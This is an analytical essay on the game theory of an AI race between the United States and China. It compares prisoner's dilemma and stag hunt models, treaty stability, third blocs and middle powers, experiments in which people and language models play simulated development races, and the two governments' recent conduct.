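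In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND expert Mazarr raises practical objections to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence first could prevent the attack. Each side would therefore watch the other with near-paranoia, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. Nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first.

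Root finds an even worse result in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want sabotage to remain a threat, but in Root's model both sides carry it out.

Sabotage deters racing only if restraint protects a bloc from attack. Suppose each bloc sabotages the other whether or not the other races, lowering its payoff by 15. The payoff from racing alone then falls from 66 to 51, and the payoff from mutual restraint falls from 60 to 45. A bloc still gains 6 by racing when its rival holds back, so the attacks leave both worse off without deterring either. For sabotage to deter racing, a bloc must be able to show that it is holding back, and its rival must then leave it alone. A doctrine of sabotage therefore needs some of the same inspections as a treaty.

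Root extends the model to include repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and weapons of unprecedented power, and each makes the competition more unstable. The result for repeated play is compatible with the earlier models in which the threat of renewed racing sustains restraint, because repetition allows better equilibria but does not guarantee them. Root finds conditions for cooperation in the final version, which includes risks that accumulate and threaten both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

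### Restraint in attacking, but not in developing

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also gather better intelligence about AI, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect their infrastructure and societies against threats that AI makes possible. The proposal depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance lets one side dominate. In an article replying to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

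If Mazarr is right about the pace, coming second would be less disastrous and war less likely. Suppose resilience raises the value of second place from 20 to 50, and less fear of attack cuts the danger of racing from 10 to 6. Each bloc then gains 4 by breaking restraint and loses 10 by stopping alone. The prisoner's dilemma is milder but persists, because reducing the risk of war also makes racing more attractive. Mazarr's proposal restrains attacks but leaves both blocs free to develop AI quickly, so it does less to reduce the danger that they lose control of it.

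Resilience can also make verification harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities so that no first strike could destroy them, but inspectors need to know where they are. One possible compromise, which Harack and colleagues list as a subject for research, is to put data centres in containers. A state could then move them to undisclosed locations while monitoring equipment continued to check what they compute.

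## Blocs are not single players

Most models of an AI race treat each bloc as a single player, and most have only two blocs. A real bloc contains firms that compete with one another and leaders who want to stay in power, and other states may join the race or try to stop it. Players may also change their strategies together, while the test for a Nash equilibrium covers only changes by one player at a time.

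### Changing course together

In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter concept, the strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. Mutual racing in the running example doesn't qualify, because both blocs would gain by stopping together. But the definition doesn't require that they would keep to the new arrangement. In a prisoner's dilemma they would not, since each would gain 6 by racing again while the other held back.

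In 1987 the economists Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a test of whether an equilibrium survives when players can make deals but cannot enforce them. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if, whenever a deal would benefit everyone in a group, some smaller part of the group, even a single member, would break it. In a prisoner's dilemma, both blocs would benefit from stopping together, but either would then gain by racing again, so mutual racing is coalition-proof.

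With two players, a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof unless another Nash equilibrium is better for both. In the stag hunt where the danger, c, is 25, mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium that is better for both than mutual racing, so mutual racing fails even the weaker test of coalition-proofness.

This suggests that free discussion should not be enough to end a race in a prisoner's dilemma. It may not be enough in a stag hunt either. The test implies that it should be, because it assumes that players will move to a better arrangement once they see that nobody would want to break it. But a bloc in this stag hunt must also be 64 percent sure that its rival will move too, and the experiments of Clark and colleagues suggest that talk alone may not make it that sure.

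### When a bloc races against its own interest

Suppose a bloc has two leading AI firms, and its rival bloc is holding back. A firm that races earns 6 more, reduces its domestic competitor's earnings by 4, and exposes the rest of the bloc to a risk equivalent to losing 9. Each firm earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Each ends up with 2 more than before, the rest of the bloc is 18 worse off, and the bloc's total falls by 14. A foreign government would see a bloc racing against a restrained rival and might conclude that the racing bloc's leaders wanted supremacy.

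A government can stop this kind of race among its firms by fining them or binding them by law. A bloc therefore behaves like one player only if its government is willing and able to overrule its firms. Firms can also sign contracts that courts will enforce, although many countries forbid cartels. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, points out in an account of environmental treaties that states have no such enforcer above them.

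*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that states in role-playing exercises often raced through their companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. Races purely between companies were less common and arose mainly when states left companies free to develop AI and ignored the risks. The paper adds that Chinese firms tend to represent the state's interests, and that the Chinese state interferes with them more often. Treating a bloc as one player may therefore fit China better than the United States.

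Leaders also have their own interests. Roussel and colleagues list these "nested games" among the things their model leaves out. An American president's party faces an election every four years, which rewards policies with quick results even if they harm the country later. With c at 25, a bloc loses 9 by breaking mutual restraint. If racing also brought its leader political support worth 12, the leader would gain 3. Two such leaders would face a prisoner's dilemma even though their countries were in a stag hunt.

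Domestic politics can also favor restraint. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In the running example, a leader who expected to lose more than 6 in political support by racing would hold back if the rival also held back.

### Bargaining at two tables

Even leaders who want an agreement have to get it accepted at home. Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at one, and political parties, government agencies and interest groups sit at the other. A country's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements that would win enough support at home. Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

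Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a slowdown whose terms determine each side's chance of reaching AGI first. With the payoffs used earlier for an unequal agreement, China would sign if it kept more than a 37.5 percent chance. If the US Senate insists on at least 60 percent for the United States, a narrow range of deals remains. If it insists on 65 percent, no deal is possible, even if both presidents want one.

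A small win-set can also be an advantage in bargaining. American negotiators told Panama several times that any new canal treaty had to be acceptable to 67 senators. But if both sides use this tactic, they may leave no agreement that both can accept.

Dictatorships can face a similar constraint. Putnam counts as ratification any domestic process needed to approve an agreement or carry it out. Japan's military, for example, had a special role in ratifying the 1930 London Naval Treaty, which limited warships. A Chinese leader who needs the cooperation of the army or large companies also has a win-set, though foreigners may find it harder to see.

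Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its promise, from involuntary defection, in which it can't get the promise accepted at home. The games described so far include only the first kind. Suppose a bloc is 90 percent sure that its rival's government means to hold back, and thinks that government has a 70 percent chance of making its legislature and firms comply. The bloc can then be only 63 percent sure of restraint, just short of the 64 percent it needs. A heavier penalty for cheating helps only if it also persuades those blocking the agreement at home. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two kinds apart, since a government that chose to cheat can blame its parliament.

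Foreign pressure can also help leaders overcome opposition at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. Putnam argues that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority within each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant but privately favoured the stimulus, and American officials sometimes asked foreign negotiators to press the United States harder on oil imports. President Carter kept his promise on oil prices even though Germany and Japan had carried out their side more than six months before he acted.

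If its partners had broken their promises, a country at Bonn would have been left with a larger stimulus than it wanted, while a bloc whose rival broke its promises in an AI race might lose its security. Bonn is therefore weak evidence that AI promises would hold without inspections. It is better evidence that foreign demands for restraint can strengthen officials who already want it, provided both governments have such officials.

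### When a third bloc stays outside

Suppose three equally strong blocs compete to reach AGI first. Coming first is worth 140, and coming second or third is worth 20. A bloc that races is twice as likely to win as one that holds back. If any bloc races, every bloc loses 25 to the danger this creates, no matter how many race. The table shows the payoffs of Blocs 1 and 2, which have agreed to hold back.

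| | Bloc 3 holds back | Bloc 3 races |
|---|---|---|
| Blocs 1 and 2 keep the agreement | 60, 60 | 25, 25 |
| Bloc 1 breaks it | 55, 25 | 43, 19 |
| Both break it | 43, 43 | 35, 35 |

If Bloc 3 holds back, the other two are in a stag hunt, and their agreement is stable because a bloc that broke it would see its payoff fall from 60 to 55. If Bloc 3 races, either of the others can raise its payoff from 25 to 43 by racing as well. Both would prefer breaking the agreement together to keeping it, so their game is now a deadlock. Their restraint no longer prevents any danger, and it gives Bloc 3 a 50 percent chance of winning.

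Bloc 3 would join if it also put the danger at 25, since racing alone would then give it only 55. But if it puts the danger at 10, it expects 70 from racing alone. One government that thinks the danger is small can therefore undo an agreement between two that take it seriously.

The result is different if each extra racer adds to the danger. If each adds 15, Blocs 1 and 2 face a prisoner's dilemma when Bloc 3 races. Each gets 25 if both keep their agreement and 5 if both break it, but a bloc that breaks it alone gets 28. The agreement is again worth having, but something has to enforce it. If each extra racer adds 25, as much as the first, Blocs 1 and 2 each do better by holding back, whatever the other does.

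*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says the agreement could fail because of countries outside it. The agreement's inspections are meant to uncover secret projects, so if a state raced openly, members would have to rely on denying it technology and on enforcement. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to leave less room for a stable pause.

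### How many members an agreement can hold

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental treaties, where each country benefits from the others' efforts and can stay outside. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many countries would join if nobody could force them to. In one version of the model, a country's net benefit is

bQ − aq²/2,

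where q is its own effort to cut pollution, Q is the total effort of all countries, and a and b are positive numbers. Members choose the effort that is best for the members as a group, and each outsider suits itself. An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

The FAO account works through an example with ten identical countries.

| Members | Benefit to each member | Benefit to each outsider | Total |
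|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country loses nothing by joining, since it gets 4,600 either way. A fourth country's payoff would fall from 6,200 to 5,600, because it would have to quadruple its effort while the other three increased theirs by only a third. The stable agreement therefore has three members and achieves about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation. If all ten countries had joined, one that left would raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600.

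The limit of three depends on the formulas assumed for costs and benefits. With other formulas, the number of countries in a stable agreement can be anywhere from none to all, but large agreements form only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. In Barrett's second model, where countries interact repeatedly, treaties can also do little when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1998) concludes in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but that what counts as small ranges from fewer than three to at least 200, depending on the problem.

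If only two blocs can reach the frontier, Barrett's limit is not an obstacle, because with two countries, both join. With more blocs, an AI race would also differ from pollution because a single racer can endanger everyone, which gives the others a strong reason to respond. When one of many countries leaves an environmental treaty, the others lose little, so they can credibly threaten only a light punishment. In the three-bloc example, an agreement among all three is stable if they all estimate the danger at 25, but it may collapse completely if one leaves.

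### Adding teams to a race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens as more teams join a race. In its model, teams that ignore safety work s times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p their haste causes a disaster and they lose everything. Teams that finish together share the prize. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

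When the prize is close and much larger than any earlier income, teams do better if all are careful than if none are, provided that p is above 1 − 1/s. This condition is the same for any number of teams. But copying leads to safety only if p is above

1 − 1/(N × Hₙ × s),

where N is the number of teams and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. The formula tests whether safety is risk-dominant, by comparing the two strategies across every possible mix of careful and careless rivals. A careful team gets a share of the prize only if all its rivals are careful too, which becomes less likely as N grows.

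If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, mutual safety is better for everyone when p is above 33 percent. The middle column below gives the results of Nash's test for the same payoffs.

| Teams | No team gains by abandoning mutual safety if p is above | Copying leads to safety if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 93% | 98% |

With two teams, a p between 33 and 67 percent gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a higher p gives a stag hunt. Carelessness is the safer choice in that stag hunt until p reaches 78 percent. With five teams, the prisoner's dilemma lasts until p reaches 87 percent. A risk of 80 percent would therefore make two teams careful, but with five teams each would still gain by being careless.

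These thresholds are far above the 10 percent estimates of some AI company heads, mostly because of how the model defines a disaster. A team can lose only its winnings, so a disaster is no worse than losing the race. If it were worse, lower risks would be enough to make teams careful. The direction of the effect is more believable than the percentages. Han and colleagues also find that when the prize is distant, teams may instead be more careful than is good for them, and this problem too becomes more common as teams are added.

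Who competes with whom matters as well as the number of competitors. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same race among 100 to about 1,000 participants, each competing only with its neighbours in a network. When everyone had four neighbours, the results barely changed. When a few participants had far more connections than the rest, carelessness became much less common. The paper suggests that regulators could influence everyone by focusing on the few best-connected participants. This finding applies better to firms in overlapping markets than to two or three governments, which have few peers to imitate.

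### Could middle powers change the leaders' choices?

States that can't win the race may still try to influence those that can. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about what a middle power is. In AI, the term usually means an advanced economy other than the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that none of these states can match either leader alone, but that together they can achieve the more modest goal of keeping some technological independence.

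In a more ambitious plan, middle powers would form an agreement to try to stop superintelligence. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with states outside the agreement, and respond to dangerous research there with penalties that rise from sanctions to economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population.

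In the running example, the coalition's penalties, like any others, would have to exceed 6 to make mutual restraint stable and 16 to remove the racing equilibrium. As with trade threats, they would have to fall on both leaders. Middle powers have one advantage over the leaders as enforcers because they are not racing themselves, so they could keep punishing both leaders after both had started to race.

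The coalition would also have to act early. If AI's growing role in research raised k from 16 to 32, with c still at 10, the two thresholds would rise to 22 and 32. A leader that expected a decisive victory might accept years of economic isolation to get it.

Keeping the coalition together is a problem like Barrett's. Suppose each member adds 2 to the penalty and loses something by belonging. Four members are enough to pass the threshold of 6, so if ten have joined, six can leave and the penalty will still restrain the leaders. Each of the remaining four has a reason to stay if it values the leaders' restraint more than what it loses by belonging. But a leader then needs to win over only one of them to bring the penalty too low to restrain the leaders.

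The leaders already pressure smaller states. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says Washington was preparing in August to warn dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also joined Beijing's. It could make a similar threat against members of a neutral group. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A coalition could reply that the leaders also depend on its members, but only if those members supply something the leaders can't soon replace.

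A post from Forethought recommends almost the opposite strategy. It predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence and leave middle powers far behind, but argues that the United States needs those powers' help to be sure of beating China. Britain and other European democracies, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should therefore help the United States and use its need as leverage. This might win them a share of the benefits, but it would give neither the United States nor China a reason to slow down.

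## What people and AI models do in experimental races

A game-theoretic model can show that racing is a bloc's best reply, but not that anyone facing the same payoffs would race. This is hard to test on governments because nobody can measure what they expect to gain or lose. In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs, work out the equilibria and see whether the players' behaviour follows them. The players are not governments and the stakes are a few pounds at most, so the results can't show how the US or Chinese government would act.

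### Two companies and one prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, describes a race adapted from Han and colleagues' model. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each player ran an imaginary company and competed against one other person.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

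A winner who had played unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of ending with nothing. The loser always kept the earnings from each round.

Suppose each player picks one action and sticks to it. If both are always safe, each can expect 59 units. If only one is unsafe, that player is sure to win and can expect 121.6 units multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, which is more than 59 as long as the maximum risk is below about 0.515. If both are always unsafe, each can expect 68 units multiplied by the same chance. This is more than the 5.4 units a player can expect from being safe against an unsafe opponent, as long as the maximum risk is below about 0.921.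 Below 0.515, the only stable outcome is for both players to be unsafe, and above 0.921 it is for both to be safe. Between the two thresholds, both outcomes are stable.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone (T) | Both safe (R) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Game | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | stag hunt | 56% |
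| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | stag hunt | 56% |

For players who stick to one action, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 0.13 and 0.515, and the researchers tested no value in that range.

People chose unsafe development equally often in the two stag hunts, although the two should have produced very different behaviour. At 60 percent risk, a player needs to be 68 percent sure that the other will be safe before safe play is the better choice. At 90 percent risk, being 3 percent sure is enough. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance and expected more safe play at the higher risk. The difference also mattered for players' earnings, since at 90 percent risk a pair that was always safe could expect £1.18 each, and a pair that was always unsafe about 14p each.

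People played unsafe more often in the 10 percent version than in the 60 percent version. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once the analysis accounts for players' backgrounds. The researchers added the 10 percent version later, and about 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

### Why safe play is fragile in this game

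Always playing safe is less stable than it appears in the table, because a rival can win by being unsafe once. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who is unsafe only in the first round finishes half a step ahead, with about a 12 percent chance of a setback. This player can expect about 97 units, compared with 59 from matching the rival's safe play. The mutual pause in Roussel and colleagues' model has the same weakness.

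The researchers therefore also considered players who copy their rival's last move. With these strategies available, always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Unsafe play is stable at 10 and 60 percent risk. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy is for both to start safe and then copy each other, which keeps both safe throughout.

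Even this richer theory predicts a sharp change between 60 and 90 percent that people did not show. The researchers simulated a population in which players copy strategies that earn more. When payoffs strongly influence whom they copy, nearly everyone plays unsafe at 60 percent and safe at 90 percent. The simulation fits people's choices best when payoffs have little influence. With those settings, a player who meets someone earning 50 units more copies that person's strategy only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if payoffs had no influence.

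Part of the explanation may be that the best choice was hard to see. At 90 percent, a player could even expect to earn more by coming second than by winning. If one player is safe in the first round and both are unsafe otherwise, the winner can expect about 12 units, while the loser keeps about 17. Because only the winner bears the risk, the experiment is also limited in what it can show about blocs. The loser of an AI race would not escape a catastrophe that the winner caused, so a better test would make both players bear the risk.

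### Falling behind, or answering a rival

The effect behind the paper's title is small. When both players had played safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent, which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to 57 percent. A player has to play safe for two rounds against an unsafe rival to fall a full step behind.

This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round move. The estimates also point the other way after a player's own unsafe move, when players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. That may simply be because people who favour unsafe development tend to get ahead by it.

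The rival's last move predicted much more. If a player had been safe in the previous round and the two were about level, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 83 percent higher when the rival had just made an unsafe move. That is equivalent to the chance of an unsafe choice rising from 50 to 65 percent. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

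The experiment therefore offers weak support for the theory that a trailing bloc gambles, and better support for the idea that people answer one unsafe move with another. The threat of renewed racing can sustain restraint only if players respond this way, but the same habit can keep a race going because each unsafe move prompts the next.

Players who were more willing to take risks were not detectably more likely to develop unsafely. The experiment measured this willingness before the race by having each player choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. If the same were true of governments, replacing a reckless leader with a cautious one would slow a race less than a change in the rival's conduct would. However, a game played against strangers for a few pounds is weak evidence of how governments behave.

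### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this game, each against a copy of itself. Five were small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Over the first five rounds, unsafe development made up 17 percent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33 percent of Claude Opus 5's and 54 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's. The three Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 percent of the time, and people chose it 56 percent of the time.

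The models differed just as much in how they responded to risk. The table shows how often each of the smaller models played unsafe.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

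The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, but the change was much smaller than the theory predicts. GPT-5-nano mostly played safe even at a 10 percent risk, where unsafe play is the only equilibrium and is slightly better for both players.

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the equilibrium. It was unsafe on almost every move when the risk was low and on almost none when the risk was high. It played against a copy of itself, so when it held back at high risk, its opponent did too. These are favourable conditions for the argument that similar players will reach the same decision, whether or not the model reasoned that way.

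People varied more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues grouped players by their moves and positions in the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player fit one of two. A model can therefore match people's average and still represent them poorly. Researchers who simulate an arms race with copies of one model may see the players consistently reach an equilibrium, or consistently depart from it, in a way that a mixed group of people would not.

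It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but their moves alone do not show that they worked out the payoffs.

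Instructions had a much larger effect on models than measured attitudes had on people. Among the models tested this way, changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. How an AI adviser would act in a race may depend more on the wording of its instructions than on which model it is.

### Adding more players

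Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, but only with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. An earlier theory by Han and colleagues predicts that careless play becomes harder to prevent as more teams join. The new races do not test this cleanly, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. In each round, all the companies share a fixed benefit of 4, and developing safely reduces a company's payoff by 1. If every company develops safely, each therefore gains 1 per round in a two-company race but loses 0.2 in a five-company race.

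The second column below lists the thresholds for larger groups, using the same calculation as for two players. It again assumes that each company sticks to one action and that the race lasts nine rounds on average. With two companies, the threshold is 0.515.

| Companies | Mutual safety is stable if the maximum risk is above | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
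| 3 | 0.69 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 22% | 84% |

Both models were less careful with four companies than with three, and slightly more careful with five than with four.

At a maximum risk of 60 percent, mutual safety is an equilibrium for two companies but not for three or more, so a player that followed its incentives might be less careful in the larger races. GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe choices did rise at that risk, from about 50 percent to between 84 and 89 percent. But they also rose by more than 20 percentage points at maximum risks of 10 and 90 percent, where adding companies doesn't change which kinds of play are stable. Something else, perhaps the longer instructions, must explain at least part of the change. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, the results can't establish whether a third bloc would make the others more reckless.

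### The same games told as stories

A real decision-maker would read about a rival's weapons programme in a briefing, not a table of payoffs. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters to language models. The team started from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers from AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out 604 in which several parties faced a strategic choice, and listed which of six standard games each might fit. It then wrote a story for each match and rejected those that were unrealistic or did not fit the game, which left 1,535 stories.

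In one prisoner's dilemma story, a defence minister and a rival must each decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons. The story describes accepting limits while the rival secretly accelerates as "by far my worst case", but gives no numbers. Each model recommends a choice for each side. The table shows how often the two recommendations together gave the highest total payoff, averaged across 15 models, with the lowest and highest scores.

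| Game | Stories | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 98% (Claude 4.5 Opus) |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 8B) |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% (Qwen3 8B) | 92% (Claude 4.5 Opus) |

The score for the game of chicken somewhat overstates performance, because the total payoff is often the same whether one side gives way or both do.

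The average scores show what models do under incentives someone else has chosen, but not which game an AI race is. GPT-5.1 matched each strategic risk to about three games on average, so the same danger could appear as a prisoner's dilemma in one story and a stag hunt in another.

The experiments also show that some models don't distinguish well between the incentives of a stag hunt and those of a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint should be easier to reach in a stag hunt, because a prisoner's dilemma rewards cheating. But Claude 4.5 Opus reached the better outcome in 98 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and only 70 percent of stag hunts. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 59 and 31 percent.

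When the models saw only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without a story, they chose the equilibrium action about 91 percent of the time. Adding the payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect in the same direction. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, equilibrium choices rose by 7.7 percentage points, and choices that were best for both sides together fell by 10.6 points. A government could therefore get more aggressive advice by giving a model a payoff table than by describing the same situation in words.

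All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Giving both sides the same adviser also makes agreement easier. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop. A bloc that relied on a cooperative adviser could do badly against one that did not.

The researchers then tried five ways of improving the outcome with six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of collectively best choices by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. The mediator result agrees with the earlier theory that a mediator can help blocs coordinate, though models that have learned to follow instructions may simply have done what the mediator recommended.

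Promises of restraint could also backfire. In chicken, both sides refused to give way in 6 percent of cases without messages or contracts, 26 percent after exchanging messages and 38 percent after signing contracts. Models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. An assurance that makes restraint safer in a stag hunt gives a bloc a reason to race in chicken, so negotiators need to know which game they are in before they offer one.

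### War games with human players

In role-playing exercises, people have to judge the incentives for themselves. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, participants act for the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Researchers who analysed these games in 2024 found that states often raced through their companies, as described earlier. An experiment with two imaginary firms could not have shown this, because it leaves out governments. But role-playing games like this have no fixed payoffs, so nobody can tell whether the players are at an equilibrium or have misjudged their situation.

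In RAND's series of Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior members of the US National Security Council who discuss a crisis over advanced AI and recommend a response to the president. The exercises can show which beliefs make people favour a more aggressive policy, but not whether two blocs would settle into mutual racing, because all the participants act for one government.

In the models, a larger first-mover advantage strengthens the motive to race. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found a similar link in an exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants who thought the first to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. Their recommendations also depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI, so two officials could agree about the technology and still disagree about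 the urgency.

The participants held these beliefs before the exercise, so it does not prove that the beliefs caused their recommendations. People who already favoured a tough line may have been more likely to believe in a decisive advantage. Predd and colleagues add that the more aggressive response would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures. A government that believed in such an advantage might therefore drop the domestic checks that slow it down.

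## What the conduct of the United States and China shows

The United States and China are both developing advanced AI fast, but we can't tell from their speed alone which game they are in, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock. The race is slight evidence against a stag hunt, since two blocs in that game might have settled on restraint instead, but distrustful rivals would probably have raced anyway.

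The games differ in what a bloc does when its rival changes course.

| What the rival does | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | race | race | race |
| Clearly holds back | race | hold back | race |
| Offers a mutual halt that both sides can enforce | accept | accept | refuse |

Real events rarely show clearly whether a bloc is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A bloc in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may slow down when its rival does because it fears a renewed race, which makes it look like a bloc in a stag hunt. A bloc in a stag hunt may keep racing because its rival's slowdown is too small or too well hidden to convince it. A government may refuse a treaty because it doubts anyone could enforce it, even if it would like the race to stop.

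Governments' statements about restraint are weaker evidence than their actions, because a bloc in any of these games has a reason to recommend restraint to its rival.

### Chips, money and copied models

The American government titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import.

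Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended this policy after the meeting. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were using in cyberattacks. This argument is about what the United States would lose by stopping alone. It is a reason to race if China races, and the United States would have that reason in all three games. Bessent's remarks leave open what the United States would do if China stopped.

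Export controls are also better evidence of rivalry than of racing. They slow China down, but they don't make American firms develop AI faster or spend less on safety. A government that wanted time for safety work might adopt the same controls as one that wanted to win whatever the risk.

The evidence from Chinese investment is mixed. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and its chief executive named AGI as the company's main goal. But American firms are spending far more. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society, puts their commitments at over $800 billion a year for 2025 to 2027 and describes China's build-out as a fraction of that.

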